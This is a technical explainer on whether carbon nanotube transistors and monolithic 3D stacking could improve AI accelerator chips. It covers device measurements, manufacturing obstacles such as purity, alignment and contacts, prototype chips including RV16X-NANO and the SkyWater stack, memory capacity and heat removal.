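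Other processor simulations found much smaller gains. Bobba, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *System level benchmarking with yield-enhanced standard cell library*, got a 1.5-fold gain for a complete processor at 16 nm. They hadn't yet tried lowering the voltage, so their result leaves out one of the nanotube's main advantages. Amarnath, Feng and colleagues, in *A Carbon Nanotube Transistor based RISC-V Processor using Pass Transistor Logic*, found a 2.9-fold gain over 16 nm silicon at 0.4 volts.

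The most recent projections compare nanotubes with more advanced silicon than earlier ones did. *Design technology co-optimization of energy-efficient digital logic using carbon nanotubes* (Gilardi, 2024) projects up to a sevenfold gain at the 2 nm node. Its model accounts for leakage that earlier models could greatly underestimate. Stanford University's *Carbon Nanotube Field-Effect Transistors* attributes a similar projected gain to three expected advantages over imec's 2 nm silicon nanosheets: 1.8 times the current density, up to 1.9 times less capacitance, and a lower operating voltage.

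It therefore seems fair to say that good nanotube transistors could improve a processor core's energy-delay product seven- to ninefold. The energy saving alone is only about threefold, and IBM's projected 1.7-fold improvement in silicon over about a decade would reduce that advantage to less than twofold unless nanotube transistors improved too.

The projection also covers only the processor core. Srimani (2022), in *Nanosystems*, estimates that data-heavy programs spend more than 80% of their time and energy moving data between the processor and memory on other chips. If the core accounts for the other 20%, making it three times as fast and three times as efficient saves only about 13% of the total time and energy.

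### What researchers have measured

The best-known single devices come from Peking University. *Scaling carbon nanotube complementary transistors to 5-nm gate lengths* (2017) describes transistors that ran at 0.4 volts, compared with silicon's 0.7. They typically needed 73 millivolts to change the current tenfold, a measure called the subthreshold swing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Scientists*, the team's 10-nanometre devices had an intrinsic delay of 70 femtoseconds, against 220 for Intel's 14 nm generation. That delay comes from the transistor's own gate capacitance and excludes the wires. Each device had only one nanotube, which the researchers conceded was unsuitable for large circuits.

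Practical circuits need dense arrays of parallel tubes, and these now carry plenty of current. In 2023 researchers at Peking University reported 2.24 milliamperes per micrometre in an array with 85-nanometre gates, more than silicon transistors of similar size. But the swing of such arrays is much worse. Sawant, Lara and colleagues (2025) put it at about 178 millivolts in *Non-ideal subthreshold swing in aligned carbon nanotube transistors*. Srimani's transistors, which have an 18-nanometre gate beneath the tubes, had a swing of about 125 millivolts.

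A poor swing cancels the voltage saving that nanotubes are supposed to provide. The last column of the table shows each swing multiplied by four, which is the gate voltage needed to change the current 10,000-fold.

| Transistor | Gate length | Swing (millivolts) | Voltage for a 10,000-fold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal limit | any | 60 | 0.24 V |
| Silicon FinFET | varies | 65–70 | 0.26–0.28 V |
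| Single nanotube, 2017 | 5 nm | 73 | 0.29 V |
| Srimani's nanotube transistors | 18 nm | 125 | 0.50 V |
| Aligned nanotube array, 2023 | 85 nm | 178 | 0.71 V |

An array with a swing of 178 millivolts can't switch that far on a 0.4-volt supply, or even on silicon's usual 0.7 volts. In Srimani's simulations of a whole processor, putting the gate beneath the tubes instead of wrapping it around them improved the energy-delay product 2.2-fold, but worsening the swing from 60 to about 100 millivolts cancelled that gain. If the same penalty applies to the projected ninefold gain, a swing of 100 millivolts would reduce it to about fourfold.

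### Charge traps

An 85-nanometre gate is long enough to control its channel easily, so the drain can't be causing the array's poor swing. When Sawant and colleagues simulated the device with perfect materials, its swing was close to the ideal 60 millivolts. Their earlier simulations had shown that crooked or unevenly spaced tubes worsen the swing by at most 12%. They suspected charge traps, which are defects in the gate insulator that can capture a charge.

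They first tried permanently fixed charges. One charge above each tube made almost no difference. To reproduce the measured swing, they needed a cluster of 15 charges, 0.15 nanometres apart, above every tube in the array. That spacing is about the length of a chemical bond, and an insulator with so many defects so close together would barely work.

Traps that fill gradually gave a much more plausible match. These transistors turn on as the gate voltage becomes more negative, and the same voltage makes the traps capture positive charge. The captured charge cancels part of the gate's effect on the tube, so the gate has to go further for the same change in current. With traps scattered at random in a sheet just above the tubes, the simulations fit

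swing ≈ 60 × (1 + 0.96 × traps per square nanometre) millivolts

One trap per square nanometre thus roughly doubles the swing. Only traps within about 0.4 nanometres of a tube have much effect, because the gate screens the rest, and about 50 filled traps per tube are enough to cause this increase. Sawant and colleagues chose the traps' energy partly to fit the measurements, so the study shows only that traps could explain the whole gap.

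A clean gate insulator is hard to deposit on nanotubes. Manufacturers form the insulator by exposing the surface to reactive gases, which attach at loose chemical bonds. A nanotube's wall has none, so the insulator forms beads instead of an even film unless a seed layer goes on first. The surfactants that keep tubes separate in solution during sorting can also leave residue.

The single-tube devices' 73 millivolts show that a nanotube can switch almost ideally, which supports researchers who expect better insulators to solve the problem. Zhang, one of the researchers behind the 2023 array, said that the group was working to bring the interface between tubes and insulator up to the standard of silicon transistors (StatNano, 2023). Sawant and colleagues are also fairly optimistic. They calculate that a transistor with a 10-nanometre channel would need only a few traps removed or neutralised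 per tube, instead of a few tens. This may not make the task much easier, because the number falls with the length of the channel and the insulator would have to be just as clean per square nanometre. With so few traps per tube, one more or one fewer could also make neighbouring transistors behave differently, and a processor needs billions of them to behave alike.

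## What stands in the way of making nanotube chips

A silicon wafer is a slice of one large crystal, so every transistor on it starts from the same material. Nanotubes come out of the furnace as a mixture of metallic and semiconducting tubes with different diameters. A manufacturer has to sort them, lay them down in parallel at an even density, connect them to metal and make closely matched n-type and p-type transistors.

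### Sorting out the metallic tubes

Without special measures, about a third of the tubes are metallic. Growth recipes can favour certain tubes, but not always useful ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe a catalyst that produces 40 to 50% (6,5) tubes, which are 0.75 nanometres in diameter, narrower than they recommend for logic.

Manufacturers therefore sort the tubes after growing them. One method mixes them into water containing two polymers, which separates into two layers. Semiconducting tubes collect in one layer, at a purity above 99.99%, and metallic tubes collect in the other. For the best purity, *Carbon nanotubes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites arrays from 2020 with 99.9999% semiconducting tubes, or one metallic tube in a million.

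Even that leaves a lot of imperfect transistors on a large chip. Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors, roughly the number on IBM's Nanostack, and each contains five tubes:

100 billion × 5 × 0.000001 = 500,000

Two metallic tubes will rarely end up in the same transistor, so about 500,000 transistors contain one. At 99.99% purity the number would be 50 million.

A transistor with one metallic tube and four semiconducting ones still switches, but it never turns off completely, because its gate can't stop the current in the metallic tube. This current wastes energy and shifts the output voltage of the logic gate, so the next logic gate may read a 0 as a 1.

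*A Manufacturing Methodology for Carbon Nanotube-based Digital Systems* (Lau, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the MIT team that built the nanotube RISC-V processor, gives the purity needed to avoid each problem. A purity of 99.999% keeps the loss in energy-delay product to 5% or less. Avoiding misread bits is much harder, because the tubes must be 99.999999% pure for a million-gate circuit to have a 99% chance that every gate has an adequate safety margin.

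### Designing around the metallic tubes that remain

The MIT team left the remaining metallic tubes in place and changed the circuit. Their method, called DREAM, relies on a difference between NAND gates and NOR gates. A NOR gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0.

In a NAND gate, either p-type transistor can connect the output to the power supply, so a metallic tube in one of them pulls the output up slightly when it should be 0. In a NOR gate, a metallic tube can instead pull the output down when it should be 1. A NOR gate also starts to read its input as 1 at a lower voltage than a NAND gate does, so it is more likely than another NAND gate to misread a NAND gate's imperfect 0.

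The design software can forbid the vulnerable pairings and build the same logic from safer ones. To test this, the team measured 2,000 transistors, some with metallic tubes, and calculated how more than a million pairs of gates built from them would behave. Over 99.99% of the NAND–NAND and NOR–NOR pairs kept some safety margin, compared with about 97% of the pairs in which a NAND gate drove a NOR gate.

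In simulations at the 7 nm node, DREAM lowered the purity requirement for a million gates to 99.99%, a level suppliers already sell. It increases energy use and delay by up to 10% each, and area by up to 20%. In the worst case, the energy-delay product rises by 21%, which would reduce the projected ninefold advantage over silicon to about 7.4-fold.

AI chips have far more than a million gates. At four transistors per gate, a chip with 100 billion transistors has 25 billion gates, or 25,000 times as many. If each million gates has a 1% chance of including one with too little margin, the chip will have about 250 such faults. Using tubes of 99.9999% purity as well as DREAM would reduce that to two or three, assuming that faults are proportional to metallic tubes. Chipmakers already tolerate a few defects by switching off faulty cores, so the purity problem looks solvable for logic. Memory may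 be harder. An SRAM cell is always the same loop of two inverters, so the software can't substitute a safer pairing, and the manufacturer would have to rely on spare cells.

### Laying the tubes parallel

The simplest way to put nanotubes on a wafer is to soak it in a nanotube solution until enough stick. Clumps of a thousand or more tubes stick too, and each can spoil a transistor. The MIT team coated the wafer with a polymer that helps hold single tubes down, then shook the clumps off with ultrasound, which reduced the number of clumps more than 250-fold.

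Soaking leaves the tubes pointing in every direction. In MIT News' *Carbon nanotube transistors make the leap from lab to factory floor*, Mindy Bishop, who led the team's later factory work, compares them to cooked spaghetti. Much of the current has to cross from tube to tube, which adds resistance. A post about that work, *Fabrication of carbon nanotube field-effect transistors in commercial silicon manufacturing facilities*, says a tenfold gain in energy-delay product requires 200 to 250 aligned tubes per micrometre, but suggests that soaking might still give a fivefold gain.

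Researchers at Peking University came closest to that density on whole wafers in 2020, by lining up sorted tubes from solution at more than 100 per micrometre. Chen and colleagues note that the tubes are still not perfectly parallel, and that some are tangled or carry leftover surfactant.

A newer method grows nanotubes on hexagonal boron nitride, an atomically flat crystal. A growing tube slides across the surface with almost no friction and folds back and forth against itself, forming an array of more than 600 parallel strands per micrometre. The strands are all the same type because they are parts of one tube. Transistors made from these arrays carry over 6.5 milliamperes per micrometre, about twice the 3.3 that the best Peking University array reached in 2023. But each array is only a few hundred nanometres wide, while a modern wafer is 300 millimetres across.

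Spacing the tubes evenly may matter more than purifying them. If tubes landed at random, with an average of five per transistor, each transistor would have a 0.7% chance (e⁻⁵) of getting none. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, about 670 million would have no channel, over a thousand times as many as would contain a metallic tube. Aligned arrays are more regular than this, but they would have to be extremely regular to bring the number of transistors without a channel close to zero.

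Early nanotube chips largely avoided the problem by using very wide transistors. The 2019 processor contains more than 10 million tubes in 14,702 transistors, or about 700 each. With random placement, that number would vary by only about 4% between transistors, compared with 45% if they averaged five tubes each. At 99.99% purity the chip also has roughly 1,000 metallic tubes, but each shares its transistor with hundreds of semiconducting ones. Transistors with modern dimensions would hold too few tubes to average out these differences.

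### Connecting metal to a nanotube

In most nanotube transistors, the metal contact lies on top of the tube and electrons pass through the tube's wall. Shorter contacts make it harder for electrons to cross. *High-Performance Carbon Nanotube Electronic Devices* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) gives typical resistances of 10,000 to 15,000 ohms per tube, not far above the theoretical minimum of 6,450. With contacts about 20 nanometres long, the resistance rises to 90,000 ohms, which limits a tube to 6 microamperes at half a volt.

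Bonding the metal to the cut end of the tube works better at small sizes. Researchers have measured a resistance of 36,000 ohms with contacts only 10 nanometres long. But this process needs high temperatures, so a group at Peking University developed a contact that touches both the wall and the end of the tube. In 2023 this design reached a gate pitch of 55 nanometres, which Peking University equates with silicon's 10 nm node, and a current of 3.3 milliamperes per micrometre.

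The industry's roadmap calls for 18-nanometre contacts after 2031, with a resistance below 232 ohms for each micrometre of transistor width. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that 40 to 70 tubes per micrometre would be enough. This corresponds to a resistance of 10,000 to 15,000 ohms per tube, which such short contacts haven't achieved. At 36,000 ohms per tube, a transistor would need about 155 tubes per micrometre, and at 90,000 ohms nearly 390. Better contacts would therefore make the alignment problem easier too.

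### Making n-type transistors that last

Silicon manufacturers make n-type and p-type regions by inserting different foreign atoms into the crystal, but in a nanotube these atoms disrupt the lattice and scatter the current. Nanotubes left in air behave as p-type anyway, because oxygen and water stick to them, so the difficulty is making n-type tubes.

In 2007 the Peking University team made good n-type transistors with scandium contacts, but scandium reacts readily with air. The MIT team instead used titanium contacts and covered the tubes with hafnium oxide that had slightly too little oxygen, which draws extra electrons into the channel. For the p-type transistors they used platinum and silicon oxide. All 14,400 NOR gates they tested, containing 57,600 transistors, worked by the fairly lenient standard that a gate's output cover more than 70% of the supply voltage.

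When the n-type transistors were left unsealed, however, their threshold voltage shifted by more than the supply voltage within eight days, probably because oxygen from the air entered the hafnium oxide. A silicon nitride coating kept the shift below 1.7% of the supply voltage for 56 days. Heating the transistors to 275 °C for five minutes before sealing them also reduced the spread in threshold voltage between devices more than tenfold. Lau reports that SRAM cells made this way worked correctly over 90 days.

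A data-centre chip has to run hot for years. Prolonged voltage and heat gradually shift the voltage at which any transistor switches on, an effect called bias temperature instability. Silicon manufacturers have detailed models that predict this shift, but according to Bharadwaj and colleagues, nobody yet has a comparable model for nanotubes. In *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, Yu, Srimani and Shulaker (2024) extended the lifetime of factory-made nanotube devices with nitride coatings and pulsed operation.

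The n-type transistors are also weaker. In aligned arrays they had reached 0.8 milliamperes per micrometre by 2022, about a quarter of the best p-type figure from the following year. Some of the fastest nanotube circuits use only p-type transistors. One of them, a ring oscillator (a loop of inverters that keeps switching), reached 8 billion cycles per second in 2020. Without n-type transistors, a circuit draws current even when it isn't switching, so it loses the main benefit of CMOS.

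Differences between the tubes themselves add more variation. As the diameter increases across the recommended range, from 0.9 to 1.3 nanometres, the band gap falls from 0.85 to 0.59 electronvolts, and the threshold voltage changes with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues consider this a barrier to dense SRAM.

### Two nanotube computers

Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford built the first nanotube computer in 2013. It had 178 transistors, all p-type, each containing 10 to 200 nanotubes. It worked on one bit at a time, could carry out only one kind of instruction and ran at 1,000 cycles per second.

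In 2019, Shulaker's group at MIT built the RV16X-NANO, a processor with 14,702 nanotube transistors, both n-type and p-type. It handles 16-bit data and keeps its programs and data in separate memory chips. The team tested all 31 instructions of a small version of RISC-V, and the first program printed "Hello, world! I am RV16XNano, made from CNTs."

Physics World gives the processor's feature size as 1.5 micrometres, comparable with that of Intel's 80386 from 1985. The Intel chip had 275,000 transistors and ran at more than 10 million cycles per second. The nanotube chip ran at 10,000 cycles per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *MIT Engineers Build 15,000-Transistor Carbon Nanotube RISC-V Chip*, so large features alone can't explain why it was slow.

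The best nanotube transistors are much faster than the RV16X-NANO's clock speed of 10,000 cycles per second suggests. Each cycle lasts 100 microseconds, and a signal passes through up to 86 stages of logic in that time, so each stage could take as long as 1.2 microseconds. In a ring oscillator that Peking University researchers made on glass in 2024, each stage took 9.86 picoseconds, less than 1/100,000 of that time. But that circuit has only nine stages, and its speed comes from carefully aligned tubes. The processor used a tangled layer of tubes, which was easier to make over a large area.

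### Into commercial factories

In 2020 the MIT group moved its process to two American companies, the chipmaker Analog Devices and the contract manufacturer SkyWater. Both made nanotube transistors on 200-millimetre wafers with the equipment they already used for silicon. Soaking a wafer in the nanotube solution had taken 48 hours in the laboratory, far too slow for a production line. The researchers cut this to 150 seconds by letting the wafer dry intermittently. They also had to make the solution clean enough to meet the factories' limits on contamination.

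The factories deliberately used tangled nanotubes, giving up about half of the projected gain to get a process that worked. SkyWater has since made a chip that stacks nanotube transistors and memory on silicon.

Commercial products have taken longer than the researchers hoped. Shulaker said in TechSpot's *Existing processors could get a boost from swapping silicon for carbon nanotubes* (2019) that they could appear in as few as five years. In 2026 researchers were still demonstrating basic building blocks. TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) describes a Peking University design that stacks an n-type nanotube transistor on top of a p-type one. The two layers have closely matched electrical performance, and an inverter worked at supply voltages from 0.2 to 1 volt. The team also made several logic gates, a four-transistor memory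 cell and a five-stage ring oscillator. These results help with the n-type problem, but each circuit contains only a handful of transistors.

### The nanotube tensor processor

*A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the nanotube chip closest to an AI accelerator, which was built at Peking University. The chip has 3,000 transistors, made from tubes of 99.9999% purity. Its multipliers are arranged in a grid and pass numbers from one to the next, as in Google's TPUs, so the chip fetches data from memory less often.

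The chip multiplies two-bit numbers, which can take only four values. A five-layer neural network based on it recognised handwritten digits with up to 88% accuracy while using 295 microwatts. Ordinary neural networks passed 99% on the same test in the 1990s, so the result shows that the arithmetic works but not that the chip is useful yet.

The team also gives an efficiency of 1 trillion operations per second per watt, or 1 picojoule per operation. This figure comes from a simulation of a larger, eight-bit chip running at 850 million cycles per second. Nvidia's H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation at its rated speed, even though multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly four times as much circuitry as multiplying eight-bit numbers. The simulated nanotube chip would therefore be less efficient than silicon accelerators already in use.

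That comparison puts nanotubes at a disadvantage, because the simulation assumes the 180 nm node, which silicon manufacturers introduced around 1999. Zhang and colleagues, whose review shares an author with the tensor processor paper, write that the simulated chip would surpass silicon, but this can only be true of silicon at a similarly old node. Any advantage at that node might disappear as transistors get smaller, since contact resistance and variation both get worse.

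Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists is 1st of* originally reported that the nanotube chip was 1,700 times as energy-efficient as Google's Edge TPU, a small silicon accelerator, but later withdrew the comparison as a calculation error. Google rates the Edge TPU at 2 trillion operations per second per watt, or half a watt for each trillion operations per second. Half a watt is about 1,700 times the nanotube chip's 295 microwatts, so the error was probably to compare the chips' power use without accounting for how much work each did. Even at the simulated efficiency, 295 microwatts would support only 0.3 billion operations per second. The team estimates that the larger nanotube chip would be half as efficient as the Edge TPU.

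### What a manufacturer would need to see

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, more than 5 million times as many as the RV16X-NANO and 27 million times as many as the tensor processor. The H100's gates are about 50 nanometres apart, while the RV16X-NANO's features measure 1,500 nanometres. Nanotube researchers have made single transistors at close to the H100's dimensions, but all the large circuits described here have much larger dimensions.

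Work on atom-thin semiconductors, a rival to nanotubes, shows what manufacturers look for at an early stage. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026) reports that imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML used standard production tools to build n-type and p-type transistors from these materials on a 300-millimetre wafer, at a pitch of 50 nanometres. About 94% of the transistors worked. That is far too low for a processor, since only about 78% of gates with four such transistors would work.

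In 2024 TSMC researchers also made p-type nanotube transistors, with a 70-nanometre channel, that carried 1.15 milliamperes per micrometre at half a volt. Their subthreshold swing was 135 millivolts, about twice that of a silicon FinFET, so the charge traps discussed in the previous section were probably still a problem.

The next convincing step would be a large SRAM array on a 300-millimetre wafer, with aligned tubes, both types of transistor and a modern gate pitch. SRAM would test almost everything at once, because a missing tube, a metallic tube or a drifting threshold voltage can each make a cell fail. A manufacturer would then need to see that the array survives accelerated ageing tests and that a full circuit beats the silicon expected by the time production could start.

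The cost depends heavily on the number of defects. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a standard formula for the share of chips that work:

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A is the chip's area, D is the number of fatal defects per unit area, and α describes how much the defects cluster, usually between 1 and 3. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of an H100, and α = 2, the yield is 51% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 4% at 1 defect per square centimetre. Nanotubes would add their own defects to those that silicon chips already have.

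A new leading-edge factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, so a manufacturer is unlikely to build one for nanotubes alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues expect existing factories to add nanotubes as an extra layer on top of finished silicon circuits. The first layers could use fairly large transistors for a few tasks, while silicon continued to do most of the computing.

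## Stacking nanotube logic and memory on top of silicon

Nanotubes are suited to a layer on top of silicon circuits because adding them doesn't require heating the wafer very much. Silicon transistors need a nearly perfect crystal, and the foreign atoms that make a region n-type or p-type settle into that crystal only at about 1,000 °C. Metal wiring can't survive such heat, so manufacturers add it after the transistors. Once the first layer of circuits is complete, the industry's accepted limit is 400 °C (O'Boyle, 2026, *A new way to build chips*).

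Nanotubes also grow in a hot furnace, but the factory puts them on the wafer afterwards from a solution at roughly room temperature. The remaining steps, such as adding contacts and gates, can stay close to the temperature limit.

### Building one layer on top of another

Monolithic 3D integration means building further layers of transistors and memory directly on top of a finished layer on the same wafer. With nanotubes, it goes roughly like this:

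1. The factory makes silicon transistors and the lowest levels of wiring in the usual way.
2. It covers them with an insulator and polishes the surface flat.
3. It deposits nanotubes and etches away those that lie where no transistor belongs.
4. It adds metal contacts, a gate insulator and gates. In some designs the gates go down first, beneath the tubes.
5. It etches holes through the insulator to the wiring below, fills them with metal, and carries on with more wiring, memory or another layer of transistors.

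Engineers call the metal-filled holes vias. Every chip already uses them to connect neighbouring levels of wiring, so factories know how to make them very small. Today's stacked products, such as high-bandwidth memory, instead consist of separate chips thinned and bonded together. Their vertical links pass through the silicon and are typically about 10 micrometres apart, according to *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018).

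In the slides *N3XT 3D MOSAIC*, Subhasish Mitra, who leads the Stanford work on stacked nanotube chips, gives 3,000 links per square millimetre for through-silicon vias and 100 million for monolithic integration, or one via every 100 nanometres in both directions. O'Boyle gives a much smaller advantage for monolithic integration, 10 to 100 times. The advantage depends on which bonded chips one compares. Newer methods join copper pads directly, and pads one micrometre apart would provide a million links per square millimetre, a hundredth of Mitra's monolithic figure.

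AI accelerators could benefit from the extra links because their memory now sits beside the processor, so all its data has to enter through the processor's edge. Vertical links can use the processor's whole area. But stacking alone isn't enough to increase bandwidth, which also requires a wider and denser interface. Ma and Patterson note that putting processing circuits into the bottom chip of a standard high-bandwidth memory stack cuts power two- to threefold but leaves the bandwidth unchanged, because the memory interface is the same.

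A big advantage of bonded stacks is that the manufacturer can test each chip first and throw away the bad ones. In a monolithic stack, a fatal fault in an upper layer also wastes the good silicon underneath. If each layer has a 90% chance of working, a three-layer stack has a 73% chance and a twelve-layer stack only 28%. Spare rows of memory cells can rescue some faulty layers, so memory is easier to stack than logic.

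### Resistive memory

The memory in these chips is resistive random-access memory (RRAM). Each cell is a thin oxide film between two metal electrodes. A voltage pulse pushes oxygen atoms out of place, which leaves a conducting filament through the film, and a pulse of opposite polarity breaks the filament. To read the cell, the chip applies a small voltage and measures the current. RRAM keeps its contents without power, and factories can make it at temperatures that don't damage wiring already on the chip.

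Each cell also needs an access transistor, which connects it to the rest of the chip only during a read or write. This transistor is normally made of silicon, so the memory takes up silicon area even though the cells sit higher up. A nanotube access transistor can be built in an upper layer, which frees the silicon for other circuits. This role is fairly undemanding for a nanotube transistor, because the transistor can be large and doesn't need a partner of the opposite type.

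In the MIT doctoral thesis *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, Yu (2024) compared nanotube and silicon access transistors on the same SkyWater wafers. The nanotube version matched the silicon one in read power, write energy, endurance and data retention, and took up the same area.

That result removes a doubt about the nanotubes but not about RRAM, whose cells wear out as the chip rewrites them. A cell that can survive a million writes would last about 17 minutes if a program rewrote it a thousand times a second. Wear matters a lot in training, which keeps updating the weights, but hardly at all for the weights of a finished model, which rarely change. RRAM is also awkward for the key-value cache, which grows with every token. *CHIME* (2026), a proposed accelerator design, therefore keeps weights in stacked RRAM and uses stacked DRAM, the ordinary type of computer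 memory, for attention. *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) argues that stacking leaves most drawbacks of such memories in place, so a chip still needs several kinds. Mitra's slides list a planned product called Inference-RAM, a separate memory chip that reads quickly and writes just well enough for the key-value cache.

Capacity is a bigger problem for large language models. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) describes an RRAM processor whose design TetraMem had just finished. Each chip holds up to 64 million four-bit weights, so a 70-billion-weight model would need about 1,100 of them. Stacked DRAM is denser, but not dense enough. SemiAnalysis reports a density of 63.7 megabits per square millimetre for a small test array that TSMC built entirely within a chip's wiring layers. At that density, one layer covering an 800-square-millimetre accelerator would hold 6.4 GB, less than a twentieth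 of the 140 GB that the same model needs at 16 bits per weight.

### The SkyWater chip

In July 2019, Shulaker showed an audience a stacked nanotube wafer from a commercial factory and called it the first of its kind, according to *World's first 3D nanotube and RRAM ICs unveiled* (Catwell, 2019). In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, working with SkyWater, presented the first factory-made stack shown to outperform a flat chip.

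The chip combines silicon CMOS, RRAM and nanotube transistors. SkyWater made it on 200-millimetre wafers with its 90 and 130 nm process, and the layers above the silicon required no more than 415 °C. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports that the chip has four times the read bandwidth and four times the computing throughput of a flat chip with silicon and RRAM, at the same area and latency (the delay before a result arrives).

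Much of the gain seems to come from the sense amplifiers, the circuits that detect the small current from a memory cell. A chip can read only as many bits at once as it has sense amplifiers, and in a flat design they take up silicon area that the memory also needs. Here the researchers put them under the memory, where the access transistors had been. Throughput rose by as much as bandwidth did, as one would expect if a shortage of data had been limiting the flat chip's arithmetic units.

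The comparison is a fair test of stacking, because the two designs differ in little else. But 90 nm was the leading node in about 2004, and even a chip four times as fast as one from that node is far slower than a current accelerator. The published result also covers speed but not energy. Yu's thesis projected that stacked designs would improve energy-delay product more than fivefold at equal area and memory capacity.

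### What the larger gains assume

The most quoted numbers for this chip come from simulations. According to Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI*, simulated designs with more layers of memory and logic perform up to twelve times as well as flat chips on AI workloads, including some derived from Meta's LLaMA model. The projected gain assumes that SkyWater or another manufacturer can build the additional layers, that they work as well as the first ones, and that the heat can escape. Stanford doesn't give the number of layers or the size of the LLaMA-derived workload, which matters a great deal because a stack can hold so little memory.

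The researchers also see a "realistic path" to an energy-delay product 100 to 1,000 times better. Mitra's slides give a similar projection of 100 to 600 times, compared with 6 times for through-silicon vias. The 100 to 600 range covers cryptography, genomics and graph problems as well as neural networks. The projection assumes many layers of logic and memory with 100 million links per square millimetre between them. The SkyWater chip's vias have the same spacing as its RRAM wires, probably several hundred nanometres in a process this old, which would give it about a tenth of the assumed density or less.

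Energy-delay product makes gains look large because it multiplies improvements in speed and energy use, so a chip that is ten times as fast and uses a tenth of the energy scores 100. Amdahl's law provides another check on the numbers. Mitra's slides put data-heavy computing at 96% memory and 4% computation. If that split holds for both time and energy, memory that took no time or energy would make the chip 25 times as fast and 25 times as efficient, and 25 × 25 = 625. The top of Mitra's range is therefore close to the gain from eliminating memory's time and energy use entirely. Srimani's estimate that data movement takes 80% of time and energy gives only 5 × 5 = 25 by the same calculation.

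A thousandfold gain needs more than stacking, even on the first split. *AI hardware hub challenges and approach*, from NW AI Hub, a research consortium that includes the Stanford group, measures the thousandfold goal against "today's best AI hardware". The consortium expects to reach the goal by combining dense stacking, new devices and systems of many stacked chips.

Several chips are necessary because an ideal chip that holds a whole model and does all the arithmetic isn't feasible. Mitra calls it the "dream chip" and describes it as a moving target, since models keep growing. The group instead connects several chips, sends few messages between them and switches off any idle parts. In a test with eight flat RRAM chips running language models of up to 96 MB, energy and running time stayed within about 10% of those of the ideal chip. That is good evidence for the method at this size, but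 a 140 GB model is about 1,500 times larger.

### Getting the heat out

Heat normally leaves a stack through a cooler on one side, so heat from the far layers has to cross all the others. *LLMET* (2026) predicts that a monolithic stack will run cooler than a stack of bonded chips because each of its layers is only a few micrometres thick, compared with dozens for a bonded chip. But most of a bonded chip's thickness is silicon, which conducts heat well. Both kinds of stack also contain insulation around the wires, which conducts heat hundreds of times less well than silicon.

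The temperature rise across a layer is

temperature rise = heat flow per area × thickness ÷ thermal conductivity

Mitra gives today's insulation a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. Suppose each processing layer produces 100 watts per square centimetre, roughly as much as a large accelerator, and 2 micrometres of insulation separate it from the next. The temperature then differs by 10 °C across the first boundary, which carries the heat of one layer. The second carries the heat of two layers, so it adds 20 °C, and the third adds 30 °C. From top to bottom, the temperature would differ by 60 °C in a stack of four layers and by 660 °C in a stack of twelve. Metal wires and vias carry some of the heat in a real chip, so the differences would be smaller, but they would still grow steeply with every layer.

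Mitra's group calculates that in a stack of four accelerator layers with an advanced heat sink, 88% of the temperature rise happens inside the stack, so a better cooler can't fix the heat problem. Designers can add metal columns solely to carry heat, but these increase the chip's area by 5% for three layers and by 78% for twelve.

The group proposes "thermal scaffolding", which combines metal columns with layers of an insulator that conducts heat better. The best candidate is diamond made of many tiny crystals, with a thermal conductivity of 105. In the example above, 2 micrometres of it would heat up by only 0.02 °C. Scaffolding reduced the temperature rise about tenfold on a test structure, and in simulations it increased the area by 5.5%. However, diamond's dielectric constant is about twice that of today's insulation, so wires surrounded by it would have twice the capacitance and need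 twice the energy to charge.

Diamond usually grows at temperatures that would ruin the wiring. The Stanford group has made its films at 400 °C or less, and *High Thermal Conductivity of Back-End-of-Line Compatible Diamond Films* (2026) also reports good heat conduction in films made at temperatures that wiring can withstand. However, diamond in one place won't be enough. *Resolving the Thermal Labyrinth inside 3D-IC Stacks* (2026) measured how heat travels through a bonded stack and used the results in simulations. Replacing the silicon base with silicon carbide lowered the peak temperature, but switching from silicon carbide to diamond gave a smaller further reduction because the wiring and bonding layers still impeded heat flow. When the simulation improved those layers as well, the remaining layers and the cooler limited heat removal.

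Ma and Patterson suggest a simpler solution for language models: running the stacked logic at a low clock speed and voltage. This would barely slow decode, which is memory-bound, but it would work much less well for training and prefill. Stacks that do a lot of arithmetic also need more current in every layer, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Innovations in 3D integration* lists both power delivery and heat as limits on the number of layers.

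### From 90 nanometres to a leading node

Nobody has built a stack like SkyWater's with leading-edge nanotube transistors. In *Omni 3D*, Choi, Gilardi and colleagues (2024) modelled one beyond the 2 nm node, with 14-nanometre gates and a 0.45-volt supply. Their design places wiring above, below and between the n-type and p-type transistors, which is possible because the upper layers can be made without high temperatures. It improves the energy-delay product twofold and reduces area 1.5-fold compared with CFETs, another stacked-transistor design. The gain comes mainly from the layout, which improved the energy-delay product of a simple test circuit by about 1.3-fold whether the channels were nanotubes or silicon.

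An early product wouldn't have to shrink the nanotubes that far. A manufacturer could put fairly coarse nanotube transistors and memory above leading-edge silicon, which would keep doing the arithmetic. TetraMem has already tested working RRAM chips at 22 nm, well below 90 nm, and designed the next one for 12 nm. But a coarse upper layer has fewer vertical links and less memory per square millimetre, so it would lose part of the projected gain.

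Mitra's plans include an AI inference chip as well as the Inference-RAM. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 Technical Program* (2026) lists a June 2026 workshop where Mitra and Robert Radway, a co-author from the University of Pennsylvania, were due to speak about dense stacks of memory and logic. The group doesn't appear to have shown a taller stack in hardware since the December 2025 chip.

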